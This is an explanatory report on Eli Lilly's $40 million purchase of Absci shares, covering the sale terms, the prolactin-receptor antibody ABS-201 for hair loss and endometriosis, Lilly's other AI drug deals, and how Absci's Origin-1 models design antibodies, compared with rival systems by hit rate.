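# Eli Lilly's $40 million investment in Absci and its AI-designed hair-loss drug

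## The investment, the companies and the basic terms

On June 24, 2026, Absci, a small biotechnology company that designs antibody drugs with generative AI, priced a $100 million sale of new shares, and the drug maker Eli Lilly bought $40 million of it. The rest went to investment firms, which Absci's announcement listed as Adage, BVF Partners, Columbia Threadneedle, Invus, Redmile and one large firm it did not name (Absci, 2026). Absci intends to spend most of the proceeds on ABS-201, an injection for pattern hair loss and, later, endometriosis. Lilly's purchase became widely known on July 1, when *Eli Lilly just placed a $40 million bet* (Lazarus, 2026), an article in the business magazine Fortune, described it as a check to cure baldness and a bet on the next popular injection after the weight-loss drugs.

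Lilly's investment made up $40 million of the $100 million share sale. Absci's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026), the legal document for the sale, allocates Lilly 5,398,111 of the 13,495,277 shares on offer, or 40 percent. A headline that Absci (2026) posted on its website on July 2 wrongly credited Lilly with the whole $100 million.

The answers to other questions are harder to look up. Did Lilly get any claim on the drug, or only shares in Absci, which owns it? What did the AI do, and how much had other researchers already worked out? Why would blocking prolactin, a hormone best known for its part in breastfeeding, make hair grow, and has ABS-201 grown hair on a person yet? Is Absci right that AI tools will get so cheap that only owning drugs will be profitable, that trials in China cut the cost of testing them, and that people will buy a baldness injection more or less directly from its maker?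 The answers depend on some facts about the two companies and a few ideas from drug development.

### Lilly and Absci

Eli Lilly, based in Indianapolis, makes Mounjaro, an injection for type 2 diabetes, and Zepbound, an injection of the same compound for weight loss. Both are GLP-1 drugs, which act on the receptor for GLP-1, a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and appetite. Lilly's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 rose 39 percent to $24.4 billion, mainly because of these two products, according to the company's *Lilly reports third-quarter 2026 financial results, raises full-year guidance* (2026). Mounjaro brought in $10.7 billion of that, 65 percent more than a year before, and the quarter's net profit was $6.45 billion, according to *礼来第三季度营收243.97亿美元超预期，上调全年营收指引* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

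At that pace, Lilly takes in $40 million in less than four hours. 金融界 reported that in the same quarter Lilly booked $4.18 billion in research costs from buying two companies, AtaiBeckley and Curevo. That is about a hundred times what it paid for its Absci shares.

Absci is a much smaller company than Lilly. Sean McClain, still its chief executive, founded it in Oregon in August 2011, and it now has its headquarters in Vancouver, Washington. Medici List, a third-party directory, lists 140 employees for 2025. Absci has changed its line of work more than once. It began in protein production, engineering living cells to make proteins for drug makers. *Absci Corporation*, an undated company profile, still lists creating cell lines for drug manufacturing among the company's services, alongside drug discovery.

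Absci then began using AI to design drugs for other companies. In November 2024 it called itself a "data-first generative AI drug creation company" and reported that it had delivered AI-designed antibody sequences to AstraZeneca, a large British-Swedish drug maker, meeting the first milestone of their collaboration (Absci, 2024). In deals of this kind, the partner may pay fees up front and during the research. If the drug does well, Absci can collect further payments and a share of sales, but that can take many years.

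By November 2025, Absci had changed its description of itself again, to a clinical-stage biopharmaceutical company, meaning one that tests drugs in people (Absci, 2025). It had also added endometriosis to its plans for ABS-201. The company already had interim human results for ABS-101, an earlier antibody that targets an immune-system protein called TL1A, and has since been looking for a partner to take over ABS-101. Two other antibodies, both for cancer, are at earlier stages. That leaves ABS-201 as the company's main near-term program.

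Absci's accounts make it fairly clear why it would want a drug of its own. Its revenue, all from partners, fell from $4.5 million in 2024 to $2.8 million in 2025, while its net loss grew from $103.1 million to $115.2 million, according to its annual results (Absci, 2026). It spent $81.4 million on research and development in 2025, and its losses since its founding had reached $624.8 million. Such losses are common for biotechnology companies with nothing on the market, which live on investors' money until a drug sells or a larger firm buys them. Absci held $144.3 million in cash and securities at the end of 2025 and expected this to last into the first half of 2028. But three months later it had $125.7 million, according to its second-quarter results (Absci, 2026), and large trials were still ahead.

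### Antibodies and their targets

An antibody is a large, Y-shaped protein that weighs roughly 800 times as much as a molecule of aspirin. The immune system makes antibodies to latch onto germs. Each kind binds one particular molecule, because the tips of the Y fit a small patch on that molecule's surface. Drug makers use this selectivity to interfere with a chosen molecule in the human body. They find or design an antibody that binds it, then produce the antibody in vats of cells.

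This is also why patients cannot take ABS-201 as a pill. The gut breaks down antibodies as it does the protein in food, so little or none of the drug would reach the blood intact. Ransi Somaratne, Absci's chief medical officer, gave Lazarus this reason for keeping ABS-201 an injection, and added that a pill version would reach the brain in ways that an injection does not. A pill would have to contain a different, much smaller molecule, and small molecules pass from the blood into the brain more easily than antibodies do. Lilly and its Danish rival Novo Nordisk already sell GLP-1 drugs as pills, so a new injection is harder to justify commercially than it was a few years ago.

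Antibody injections can be less frequent than pills because antibodies tend to stay in the blood for weeks, while many drugs taken as pills are gone within a day. How long a drug lasts is usually measured by its half-life, the time it takes for the amount in the body to fall by half. Absci hopes that two or three injections of ABS-201 over six months will be enough.

A drug's target is the molecule it acts on. The target of ABS-201 is the prolactin receptor (PRLR), a protein on the surface of cells. When the hormone prolactin attaches to the receptor outside the cell, it sets off a chain of chemical changes inside. An antibody that attaches to the receptor can prevent those changes.

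A drug can fail because it binds weakly to its target, binds to other molecules as well, or leaves the body too quickly. It can also bind exactly as intended and still not help the patient, because the target matters less to the disease than its designers hoped. Good design, by AI or by hand, helps with the first problem but does very little about the second, which is largely a matter of choosing the right target. Only trials in patients can show whether that choice was right.

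### From design to approval

Once a team has a promising design, it makes the antibody in the laboratory and measures how tightly it binds. Tests on cells and tissue come next. For ABS-201, these included tests on human hair follicles kept alive outside the body. Animal tests follow, mainly to find out which doses do harm but also to look for signs of benefit. They are a much better guide to a safe starting dose than to whether a drug will work in people. If the regulator agrees (in the US, the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA), human trials can begin, conventionally in three phases.

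**Phase 1** trials test a drug's safety and measure what the body does with it, usually in a few dozen people, who are often healthy. In a common design called a single ascending dose study, a small group gets one low dose. If nothing alarming happens, the next group gets a higher dose, and so on. A multiple ascending dose study works the same way with repeated doses. Absci's first trial of ABS-201, HEADLINE, includes both. By May 2026, Absci had given single doses to all four planned groups of healthy volunteers and had started repeated doses in people with hair loss (Absci, 2026).

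A Phase 1 trial with no safety problems is only limited good news, because small trials usually catch common side effects but often miss rare ones. If a side effect affects one person in ten, a trial of 30 people has about a 4 percent chance of missing it (0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times). If it affects one in a hundred, the chance is about 74 percent. A trial in healthy volunteers without hair loss also cannot show whether a drug regrows hair.

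**Phase 2** trials test whether a drug helps patients, typically dozens to a few hundred of them, and at what dose. The first controlled evidence that the drug has its intended effect is called proof of concept, and this result often decides a small company's future. HEADLINE is a combined Phase 1/2a study, so it is also meant to provide early evidence of this kind for hair loss. STORYLINE is a separate Phase 2 trial for endometriosis. Absci (2026) plans to enroll people with surgically diagnosed endometriosis and moderate to severe pain from it, and to measure efficacy and safety.

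**Phase 3** is the large, expensive phase, with hundreds or thousands of patients, often split between two separate trials so that a chance result in one does not decide the outcome. Regulators base approval mostly on Phase 3 because only this phase has enough patients to measure the size of the benefit precisely and reveal less common harms. With 1,000 people on the drug, a side effect that affects one in a hundred is almost certain to appear. Kartal Allen (2026) reported in *Lilly-backed Absci banks $100m to progress endometriosis, hair loss therapy* that Absci hopes to go straight from HEADLINE to two global Phase 3 trials in men with pattern hair loss in late 2027. If the FDA agrees, Absci would not need a separate Phase 2 trial in hair loss.

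None of these trials can show much about benefit without a comparison group. Hair sheds more in some seasons than in others. Pain comes and goes, and people tend to join a pain trial when theirs is bad, so many of them would feel better a few months later whatever they took. Expecting to improve also changes how people rate their pain or the look of their hair. Researchers therefore randomly assign some participants to a placebo, an injection that looks the same but contains no drug. The drug's effect is the difference between the groups, so if hair counts rise by ten on the drug and by eight on placebo, the drug accounts for two of the ten.

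Blinding means that participants do not know which injection they got. In a double-blind trial, the doctors who treat and assess them do not know either. Otherwise, their expectations could affect the results. A doctor who knows that a patient is on the real drug may see new hair more readily, and a patient who knows it may be quicker to blame the drug for a headache.

While a trial is still blind, a company can publish only blinded aggregate data, which pool the drug and placebo groups. Readers therefore can't tell how side effects were split between the groups. For example, if 30 participants took the drug, 10 took placebo and there were 10 headaches in total, all 10 might have occurred on the drug, which would be a warning. But if five occurred in each group, headaches were three times as common on placebo. Absci's safety results of June 2026 were pooled in this way.

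### Pattern hair loss and endometriosis

Pattern hair loss is ordinary baldness, male or female. Its medical name, androgenetic alopecia, refers to androgens, the group of hormones that includes testosterone. In people with an inherited susceptibility, hair follicles on parts of the scalp gradually shrink and produce shorter, finer hairs, until the hairs are barely visible. Men usually lose hair at the temples and crown, while women's hair more often thins along the parting. Alopecia areata is a different condition, in which the immune system attacks the follicles and hair comes out in patches.

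On the *Q2 2025 Absci Corp Earnings Call*, McClain said that pattern hair loss affects about 80 million adults in the US, which would be roughly three in ten. In March 2026 Absci's finance chief, Jonasson, estimated that only 15 to 18 million Americans could be in the market for a treatment, as MarketBeat reported. He then assumed that the effects of one course would last two or three years, which leaves 5 to 9 million people to treat in any one year (15 million divided by three, 18 million divided by two). No human trial of ABS-201 had tested that assumption.

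Minoxidil and finasteride already treat hair loss, but both must be used regularly, and the benefit tends to fade once a person stops. Absci's executives stressed this weakness to Kartal Allen.

Endometriosis is a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it, for example on the ovaries or the wall of the pelvis. It often causes pain, sometimes severe, and can make it harder to become pregnant. Absci says it affects up to 10 percent of women worldwide and about 9 million in the US. Ten percent of all adult women in the US would be more than 13 million, so the smaller number implies either a lower rate or a count restricted to women of childbearing age. Any estimate is also less reliable than one for baldness, which is visible. Doctors have traditionally confirmed endometriosis by surgery, and many women with the disease never have the operation.

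Somaratne told Kartal Allen that the approved drugs for endometriosis commonly cause menopause-like effects, including hot flashes and bone mineral loss. According to Absci, the FDA has not approved any disease-modifying treatment, one that changes the course of the disease instead of only easing its symptoms. Lazarus noted that no antibody is approved for either condition. All the patient numbers here come from Absci, which has an obvious interest in large ones, though nobody disputes that both conditions are common.

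## What Lilly's $40 million bought

Lilly paid $40 million for about 3 percent of Absci and a place for one Lilly executive on an Absci advisory board. It got no rights to ABS-201. Large drug makers have at least four ways to pay for a smaller company's work, and some would have tied Lilly to the drug much more closely.

### Shares, licences, options and acquisitions

In a minority shareholding, the larger company buys less than half of the smaller one's shares, often only a few percent. Shares usually carry votes on matters such as electing directors, but a 3 percent holder can't decide which trials the company runs or who sells its drugs. If a drug fails, the shares lose value, but the buyer can't lose more than it paid. If the shares trade on a stock exchange, the buyer can also sell them.

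A licence gives the larger company the right to develop and sell a particular drug. That company usually runs and pays for the later trials, so it takes over most of the control and much of the risk. It limits that risk by paying in stages. In August 2026, for example, Lilly licensed an early drug program from OmniAb, an antibody-discovery company. Sterling (2026) reported in *OmniAb Jumps 13% on Eli Lilly Ion Channel Collaboration* that OmniAb will get an upfront payment, up to $370 million if the program reaches agreed milestones, and a percentage of any sales as royalties. If the program fails in the laboratory, Lilly will owe little or none of the $370 million.

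An option is the right to license a drug, or buy its owner, later on terms agreed now. For example, a drug maker might pay $40 million today for the right to license a drug for another $200 million once the Phase 2 results are in. If the results are good, it can license the drug at that price even if a rival would pay more. If not, it can decline the license and lose the $40 million. Until the drug maker decides, the smaller company that owns the drug runs the trials and makes most of the decisions.

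In an acquisition, the buyer takes over the whole company, including its debts and any lawsuits. The buyer has full control and bears most of the loss if the main drug fails. Lilly acquired AtaiBeckley and Curevo this way in the third quarter of 2026. A buyer can sometimes buy the rights to a single drug instead. Kartal Allen reported that the German company Bayer sold the rights to HMI-115, an older antibody against the prolactin receptor, to the Chinese company Hope Medicine in 2019.

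Companies often combine upfront licence payments with share purchases. PharmaShots' *ABL Bio Secures Upfront Payment and Equity Investment from Lilly* describes a deal in which Lilly paid the antibody company ABL Bio $40 million upfront and bought $15 million of its shares, under a licence and research agreement worth up to about $2.6 billion. Lilly's $40 million investment in Absci went entirely on shares.

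### The terms of the sale

Absci sold its 13,495,277 new shares for $7.41 each through four banks: Jefferies, J.P. Morgan, TD Cowen and Guggenheim. In an underwritten offering like this one, the banks buy the shares from the company and resell them to investors. Their fee was 6 percent, or $6 million. After the fee and about $400,000 in other costs, Absci received $93.6 million, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the company's second-quarter report to US regulators.

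Lilly bought shares in the same offering as Adage, BVF Partners and the other investment firms, and paid the same price. Absci's prospectus noted that this was the stock's closing price on June 23, the day before, so Lilly's price included no premium or discount.

The deal gives Lilly no program rights, according to Absci's second-quarter results. Absci has called it a strategic investment, a collaboration and a partnership. In the results, it described the partnership as "tailored around the clinical development strategy for ABS-201." On the conference call about those results, Jonasson said that Absci plans to develop the drug itself, and McClain said that it also plans to take the drug to market itself (*Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

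The most concrete part of the partnership is a seat on the Endometriosis Advisory Board for ABS-201. It went to Axel Haupt, a doctor whom Absci introduced on the call as Lilly's senior vice president for clinical investigation. Absci set up the board in March, three months before the share sale, with specialists from Yale, Duke, the Mayo Clinic and the University of California, San Francisco (Absci, 2026). Members of such a board advise on, for example, which patients to enroll in a trial and how to measure their pain. Unlike company directors, they don't approve budgets or hire and fire the chief executive.

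On the same call Vamil Divan, an analyst at Guggenheim, recalled that Absci had talked in 2025 about likely signing a partnership by the end of that year, and asked whether it had. McClain answered that the Lilly deal achieved "that large pharma partnership". This is a generous way to count. Absci has announced no fees, milestone payments or royalties from Lilly of the kind that its drug-design partnerships can bring. Its revenue for the second quarter was $0.3 million, and substantially all of it came from foreign partners. (The Lilly deal was less than a week old when the quarter ended, so this proves little by itself.)

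Before the sale, Absci expected its money to last into the first half of 2028. It now expects the money to last into the second half of that year. Jonasson said the new capital also supports a larger endometriosis trial than Absci had planned. Absci's operations used about $9 million a month in the first half of 2026, so Lilly's $40 million of the proceeds would cover roughly four months at that pace.

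### What the stake is worth

Lilly bought 5,398,111 shares, or 3.2 percent of the 168.8 million that Absci expected to have outstanding after the sale. Absci based that estimate on its share count at the end of March. By June 30, Absci had 171.6 million shares outstanding, which made Lilly's stake 3.1 percent.

On June 24, the day Absci announced the sale, its stock closed at $10.07, up 36 percent, according to the quote page *Absci Corporation*. At that price Lilly's shares were worth $54.4 million, a paper gain of $14.4 million in a day. Absci (2026) had published its first human results for ABS-201 at 6:30 that morning and announced the share sale at 6:35, so nobody can tell from the closing price how much of the rise was due to the results and how much to Lilly's involvement.

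The timing also means Lilly paid a price set before the trial news. It isn't publicly known whether Lilly had seen the results when it agreed to buy. Banks often approach large investors privately before a sale like this, and may show them unpublished information if the investors promise not to trade on it until it is public. If that happened here, the other buyers may have seen the results too.

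Lilly's percentage stake in Absci will probably shrink. Absci pays for its research largely by issuing new shares, and its share count rose by 49 percent between the end of 2024 and June 2026, from 115.4 million to 171.6 million. If the count grew at the same rate for another 18 months, Lilly's stake would fall from 3.1 percent to about 2.1 percent, unless it bought more shares.

It may also be hard to know whether Lilly still holds the shares. A shareholder with more than 5 percent of a US-listed company generally has to report its stake publicly, but Lilly's stake is well below that. The 60-day ban on selling described in the prospectus applied to Absci and its officers and directors, and it ended in August.

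### Errors in the coverage

The worst mistake was a headline on Absci's website that credited Lilly with the whole $100 million. Absci's *Portland-area biotech receives $100M investment led by Eli Lilly* (2026), another headline posted there on July 2, is closer to the truth. Lazarus also wrote that Lilly "led" the offering, but Absci listed Lilly as one of several participants.

Lilly "led" the sale in the sense that it was very probably the largest buyer, since it took 40 percent of the shares and six other named or described investors took the rest. But in startup funding, where the term is common, a lead investor negotiates the price and terms for everyone and often gets a board seat. There is no sign that Lilly did either. It paid the market price, and the four banks managed the sale.

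The date is also easy to get wrong, because the best-known articles came out a week after the sale. Lazarus wrote that the deal closed on the day Absci released its trial data, but the shares were only priced that day, and Absci expected to deliver them about a day later. This small error matters only to someone trying to work out who knew what when.

Lilly's money went into Absci's general funds, and Absci warned buyers in its prospectus that management has broad discretion over how to spend it. Somaratne told Kartal Allen that the company would focus on endometriosis first. The suggestion that Lilly paid for a baldness cure, found in Absci's *Eli Lilly dives into hair loss treatments* (2026) and Fortune's line about a check to cure baldness, is more misleading still. Lilly already sells a hair-loss treatment, Olumiant, a pill that the FDA approved in 2022 for severe alopecia areata, the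 autoimmune form of hair loss.

### Does the purchase endorse the drug?

Lazarus wrote that the race to prove an AI-designed antibody in people "just got a very powerful backer". Pkhakadze (2026), in *Computational Biology Enters the Clinic*, took the investment as a sign that large drug makers are confident in computational biology. These are separate claims, since Lilly could believe in ABS-201 without caring how Absci designed it, or be interested in Absci's design methods without believing in ABS-201.

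Lilly's purchase can reasonably be read as a sign of confidence in the drug. Lilly employs many people who know how to judge an antibody and a trial plan, which most investment funds can't match. It also paid mostly for Absci's prospects. In the prospectus, Absci calculated that after the sale it would have $1.33 per share in net tangible assets, meaning cash and other physical or financial property minus debts. Lilly paid $7.41 per share, so the other $6.08 was for what Absci's drugs and technology might become. That comes to about $33 million across Lilly's shares, and ABS-201 is by far the most advanced drug that Absci intends to keep.

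Lilly can also learn from the investment. McClain told Lazarus that the $40 million buys Lilly "tickets to the game", which Lazarus took to mean proximity. Haupt's seat should let Lilly see early and in detail how Absci plans to test ABS-201 in endometriosis. Some of that would carry over to hair loss, because both programs use the same antibody and share much of the safety and dosing data. If blocking the prolactin receptor works, Lilly would know the drug and the people developing it before most rivals did. It could then offer to license ABS-201 or buy Absci, although it would have no contractual advantage over other bidders.

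Lilly's investment is a reason to be curious about the drug. If the company paid to follow the trial closely, it presumably doesn't know yet how the trial will turn out.

The sum is also tiny for Lilly, which spent about $11 billion on research and development in 2024 and has spent more since. At the 2024 rate, $40 million covers about a day and a third. A company can spend that much on an idea it thinks will probably fail if success would pay well enough. Suppose success would raise Absci's shares to $37.05, five times the $7.41 Lilly paid, and failure would leave only the $1.33 a share in net assets. Lilly would then break even on average with about a 17 percent chance of success (the $6.08 a share it could lose, divided by the $35.72 between the two outcomes). If Absci had spent all its assets by the time the drug failed, the figure would be 20 percent. The fivefold gain is invented, but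 the same reasoning applies to any large payoff. Since Lilly paid the market price, its purchase suggests only that it was about as hopeful as Absci's other shareholders.

Lilly has neither a licence to ABS-201 nor an option on one, and the public documents don't show whether this reflects Lilly's doubts or Absci's ambitions. If Lilly were confident in the drug, one would expect it to want rights before any good results on hair growth drove up the price. But Absci may not have been willing to sell them. Its executives say repeatedly that they want to bring the drug to market themselves, which would give the company good reason to refuse an option or ask far more than $40 million for one.

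Which advisory group Lilly has a seat on matters more for judging the headlines about baldness. Absci has a separate group, the ABS-201 Scientific Advisory Board, to guide the hair-loss work, and added two dermatologists to it, Rodney Sinclair and David Goldberg (Absci, 2025). It has not announced a seat for Lilly there. On the August call, Jonasson thanked Lilly for its interest in prolactin "within pattern hair loss, women's health, and beyond", though that is Absci's account of Lilly's thinking. If Lilly bought the shares with one use of the drug in mind, endometriosis is the better guess.

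Absci has made a similar argument before about another investor, the chip maker AMD. In January 2025 AMD bought 5,714,285 Absci shares for $20 million, or $3.50 each. AMD got more shares than Lilly while spending half as much. According to Absci, AMD paid about $2.5 million above the market price, and the two companies agreed to work on getting Absci's design models to run well on AMD's chips and software. Absci later told investors, in *ABSI Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), that the purchase reflected AMD's "conviction" in Absci's AI platform.

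AMD may have had a simpler motive for investing. It competes with Nvidia to sell AI chips, and a drug company that runs its models on AMD hardware helps it attract other customers. Lilly's investment is better evidence for ABS-201 because Lilly knows far more about drugs and doesn't sell chips, but it is still weak evidence. It suggests that people at Lilly find the prolactin receptor interesting enough to watch. A single placebo-controlled result on hair counts would be a much better indication of whether ABS-201 works.

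### Lilly's other AI deals

The Absci purchase is weak evidence of Lilly's confidence in AI, though Pkhakadze read it that way. Absci has not announced that Lilly will use its design software or get any antibodies from it. Several other arrangements, in which Lilly gets a drug, a design tool or data, are much better evidence.

The largest deal by headline value is with Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find and design drugs. Medical Daily's *Eli Lilly's $2.75 Billion AI Bet on Anti-Aging Drugs* (2026) put the deal at $2.75 billion and described it as targeting age-related diseases. Lilly pays Insilico for rights to drugs, and $2.75 billion is the most it would pay. Most of such a total is milestone payments, which Lilly will owe only if drugs advance through trials, win approval or sell well. In the ABL Bio deal, where the split is known, the $40 million upfront payment was about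 1.5 percent of the total. Comparing the Insilico total with the $40 million for Absci's shares is therefore misleading, since Lilly paid all of the Absci money at once.

Industry slang for these totals is "biobucks". *Lilly arms itself with multibodies via $1B pact* (Taylor, 2026) used the term on December 1 for Lilly's new agreement with Biolojic Design, an existing partner. The agreement could cost Lilly more than $1 billion and covers multispecific antibodies, which bind two or more targets at once. Five months after buying into Absci, Lilly was still getting new antibodies in the usual way, through a research deal with staged payments.

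Lilly also pays to use antibody-design AI from the startup Chai Discovery. Under a collaboration announced in January 2026, Lilly can use Chai's models to design antibodies in-house against targets it chooses, and Chai is to train another model for Lilly's exclusive use, with Lilly contributing its own laboratory data. The deal gives Lilly no stake in ABS-201 or any other Absci or Chai drug. Because it does provide access to AI antibody design, Lilly had little need to buy Absci shares for that purpose. This makes it somewhat more likely that Lilly was interested in Absci because of prolactin.

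With TuneLab, which Lilly opened in September 2025, Lilly is the one supplying the AI models. Small biotechnology companies can use models that Lilly trained on years of its own experiments, for example to predict whether a molecule will be toxic or how long it will last in the body. In return, they contribute data instead of money. Lilly uses a method called federated learning, in which each company's data stay on computers it controls. The model trains there, and only the resulting changes to the model go back to be combined with those from other companies. Lilly gets better models without seeing the raw data, and it gets to know many small companies early.

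The day after the Absci sale, The Irish Times' *Eli Lilly deploys weight-loss cash on ‘App Store’ for scientists* (2026) described Lilly's AI work with small companies. It quoted Kevin Gade, an investment analyst, who thinks AI will have to learn from successful scientists over a long time to work. If Gade is right, records of past experiments, including the failures that companies rarely publish, may be worth more to Lilly than another design model.

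Lilly works with Nvidia to get the computing power all this takes. In October 2025 Lilly announced a supercomputer with more than 1,000 Nvidia processors to train its own models. In January 2026 the two companies announced a joint laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area and said they would put up to $1 billion into it over five years, including staff and equipment. Lilly contributes biologists, chemists and data, and Nvidia contributes engineers and hardware. Nvidia also gets a large customer and a chance to learn what drug makers need.

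## What it means for an antibody to be designed by AI

Absci describes ABS-201 as an AI-designed antibody. A company can use that term even if AI did only one of at least four jobs: choosing the target, generating a binding region from scratch, improving an antibody that already binds, or predicting properties such as how long an antibody will last in the blood. Other researchers had found ABS-201's target years earlier. Absci says it optimised the antibody with its AI platform, but its descriptions of the drug don't make clear whether AI generated the binding region.

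### The jobs AI can do

Absci gives ABS-301, an experimental cancer antibody, as an example of AI helping to choose a target. Absci (2024) found the target with a method it calls Reverse Immunology. According to Absci's *Unlocking differentiated biology with generative AI*, the method starts with samples from patients whose immune systems responded unusually well. It yields both a possible target and a human antibody that binds it. Because the patient's immune system has already made the binding region, AI doesn't need to generate one, but it can improve the antibody.

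When people hear "AI-designed", most probably imagine a model generating the part of the antibody that binds the target. An antibody is shaped like a Y, and each arm ends in six loops, called complementarity-determining regions, which touch the target. Three belong to the heavy chain and three to the light chain, the two kinds of protein chain that make up the Y. The antibody-modelling paper *AbTune* explains that the third heavy-chain loop varies most and often makes most of the contact. In de novo design, a model proposes loops without starting from an antibody known to bind the target. Absci says it made ABS-101, its antibody against TL1A, this way and then optimised it.

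Improving an existing binder is easier, because the starting antibody already shows roughly where and how to bind. The usual measure of success is binding affinity, given as K_D, the concentration of free antibody at which half of the target molecules have an antibody attached. A lower K_D means tighter binding. At a free antibody concentration C, the share of target molecules with an antibody attached is C / (C + K_D).

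Absci's *Scaling Data and AI for Multioptimized Biologics* (2024) describes an antibody that bound the alpha and delta variants of the COVID-19 virus well but the beta variant poorly. Optimising it with AI lowered the K_D for beta from 607 to 16 nanomolar (nM, billionths of a mole per litre). At a concentration of 100 nM, the original would occupy about 14 percent of the beta target and the new version about 86 percent. Binding to the other two variants also became about three times as tight.

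An antibody that binds tightly can still make a bad drug. It may clump, provoke an immune reaction or stick to molecules other than its target, which is called polyreactivity. *Advances in database resources and computational methods for predicting antibody polyreactivity* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that predicting polyreactivity early can help developers choose safer candidates.

Absci published its own work on the problem, "Efficient inference of non-polyreactive antibody variants dependent on local fine-tuning", in the journal mAbs in 2026. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a narrower set of data. "Local" presumably refers to data on close variants of the antibody being studied. If so, the method needs new laboratory measurements for each new antibody as well as its amino-acid sequence.

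### How a model generates an antibody

*Origin-1* (Levine, King and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Absci scientists, is the company's most detailed account of de novo design. It describes a set of models, also called Origin-1, that generate candidate antibodies and then rank them.

People still first choose the target, supply its three-dimensional structure and mark the epitope, the patch on its surface where the antibody should bind. For Origin-1, the team picked these patches by reading the literature and looking for promising features such as knobs and hollows. It also took the framework, the part of the binding region outside the loops, from four existing drugs, including trastuzumab for breast cancer and dupilumab for eczema. The models therefore designed only the loops.

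A model called AbsciDiff then generates the shape of the loops and their position against the target. It is a diffusion model, the same broad type as many image generators. In training, the software adds random noise to the positions of atoms in known structures, and the model learns to recover the originals. It starts each new design from random positions and removes the noise step by step, guided by the target, the framework and the marked patch. Absci built AbsciDiff by further training Boltz-1, an open-source program for predicting protein structures.

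A laboratory needs a sequence of amino acids to make an antibody, so a second model, IgDesign2, proposes one that should fold into the desired shape. It picks amino acids one at a time, taking account of those already in place, and a language model trained on antibody sequences then revises the result. Absci's *Publications* page lists an earlier model, IgDesign, that did only inverse folding, the task of finding a sequence for a given shape.

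The third component, AbsciBind, filters the designs. It runs each sequence through AlphaFold-Multimer, a structure predictor from Google DeepMind, and uses the predictor's confidence score to rate how well the two proteins fit together. It also discards designs whose predicted antibody sits more than 5 ångströms, the width of a few atoms, from its intended position. But AlphaFold-Multimer gets the intended structure as a template, so a match is weaker evidence than it would be if the prediction were blind.

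Most designs are never made into physical antibodies. For each target, AbsciDiff generated about 80,000 structures in a first round and 240,000 more in a second, which concentrated on the settings that had worked best. IgDesign2 then generated 320 sequences for each of the 500 most promising structures. After the final filter, Absci ordered at most 95 antibodies per target from a contract manufacturer, which made them in hamster cells.

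In the first laboratory test, the researchers fixed each antibody to a chip, washed the target protein over it and measured how quickly the target attached and fell off. They counted an antibody as a binder only if the target attached to it and at least two unrelated proteins did not.

In principle, the results, including failures, then go back into training. Absci says it can complete a cycle of training, design and testing in as little as six weeks, and in *Introducing Origin-1* it credits years of its own data for the system. The paper describes a smaller role for that data. Levine and colleagues trained the structure and sequence models on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and used earlier Absci laboratory results to check how well AbsciBind separates binders from non-binders. The retraining cycle may well matter more in Absci's unpublished work.

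### Hit rates, and what Origin-1 achieved

A hit rate is the share of tested designs that bind. At a 1 percent hit rate, a team can expect one binder per 100 designs on average, but all 100 will fail about 37 percent of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). The table shows how many designs a team needs if each has the same independent chance of binding.

| Hit rate | Designs to expect one binder | Designs for a 95 percent chance of at least one |
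|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 14 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |

A small team can order 14 antibodies and test them by hand. Three thousand would need automated screening.

Absci tested Origin-1 on ten human proteins that made hard targets. Levine and colleagues had found no published structure showing another protein attached to any of them, so the models had no example of where a binder might fit. They had missed one such structure, for a protein called AZGP1, but had told the model to aim at a different site on it. The first test, of at most 950 antibodies, found nine binders against four of the ten proteins, a hit rate of about 1 percent.

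If every design had a 1 percent chance of binding, 95 designs per target should have produced at least one binder for about six of the ten proteins. They produced binders for only four, and two of those accounted for seven of the nine binders. The sample is small, but the result fits the common-sense view that some targets are much harder than others, and a company with one target in mind can't count on an average.

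A second type of binding test confirmed only three of the nine hits, which lowers the hit rate to about 0.3 percent of all the designs. The binders against two of the proteins, CHI3L2 and IL36RA, were too weak to confirm. Absci then made 94 variants of each leading design, each with a single amino acid changed, and chose them with help from AbsciBind and several language models. The best CHI3L2 variant bound about four times as tightly as the original, and the best IL36RA variant 68 times as tightly. Both passed the second test, so two of the four de novo successes were confirmed only after this AI-assisted improvement. The original IL36RA antibody had no effect on cells, but the best variant blocked the protein's action, reaching half its full effect at 104 nM.

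The most convincing result came from electron microscopy, which Absci used to solve the structures of two of its antibodies attached to their targets, COL6A3 and AZGP1. In the third heavy-chain loop, the atoms were typically within 0.7 ångströms of the positions predicted by the computer model for the COL6A3 antibody and 1.4 for the AZGP1 antibody, which is about an atom's width or less. An antibody that bound by luck would be very unlikely to match its predicted position so closely.

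These antibodies are still far from being drugs. The best one against AZGP1 tended to stick to itself and to unrelated molecules. In a polyreactivity test with insulin, it scored 15.8, while the antibodies against the other three proteins scored between 3.0 and 3.6. Absci nevertheless counts it among its "developable" antibodies, which seem fit to manufacture and use as drugs.

Origin-1 is still an advance on the company's earlier approach. Absci's *Design of Functional Developable and Potent Antibodies Using Generative AI* (2024) describes a similar pair of models, which took the target's structure, the epitope and a framework and produced new loops. But at that time the company ordered only the heavy-chain loops, as a library for screening. Two years later, with Origin-1, it designed all six loops and tested fewer than 100 complete antibodies per target.

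### Rival design systems

Several competitors report much higher hit rates. inventcures' *Antibodies from Thin Air*, an online comparison, collects these figures.

| System | Developer | Designs per target | Best K_D | Listed hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-X2 | Latent Labs | 4–24 | 0.026 nM | 50% |
| Chai-2 | Chai Discovery | 50–100 | 0.45 nM | 48% |
| JAM-2 | Nabla Bio | 45–100 | below 0.1 nM | 39% |
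| Origin-1 | Absci | fewer than 100 | 89 nM | 4% |
| RFantibody | David Baker's laboratory, University of Washington | more than 9,000 | 1.4 nM | 1–2% |

The percentages in the last column measure different things. Latent-X2's 50 percent is the share of targets for which it found a binder. The 4 percent listed for Origin-1 matches the share of its designs that bound to its best target, AZGP1, which was four of roughly 95. Across all ten targets, about 1 percent of its designs bound. Origin-1 found binders for 40 percent of its targets, so the comparable figures are 50 and 40 percent, not the more than twelvefold difference in the table, and the two systems were tested on different targets.

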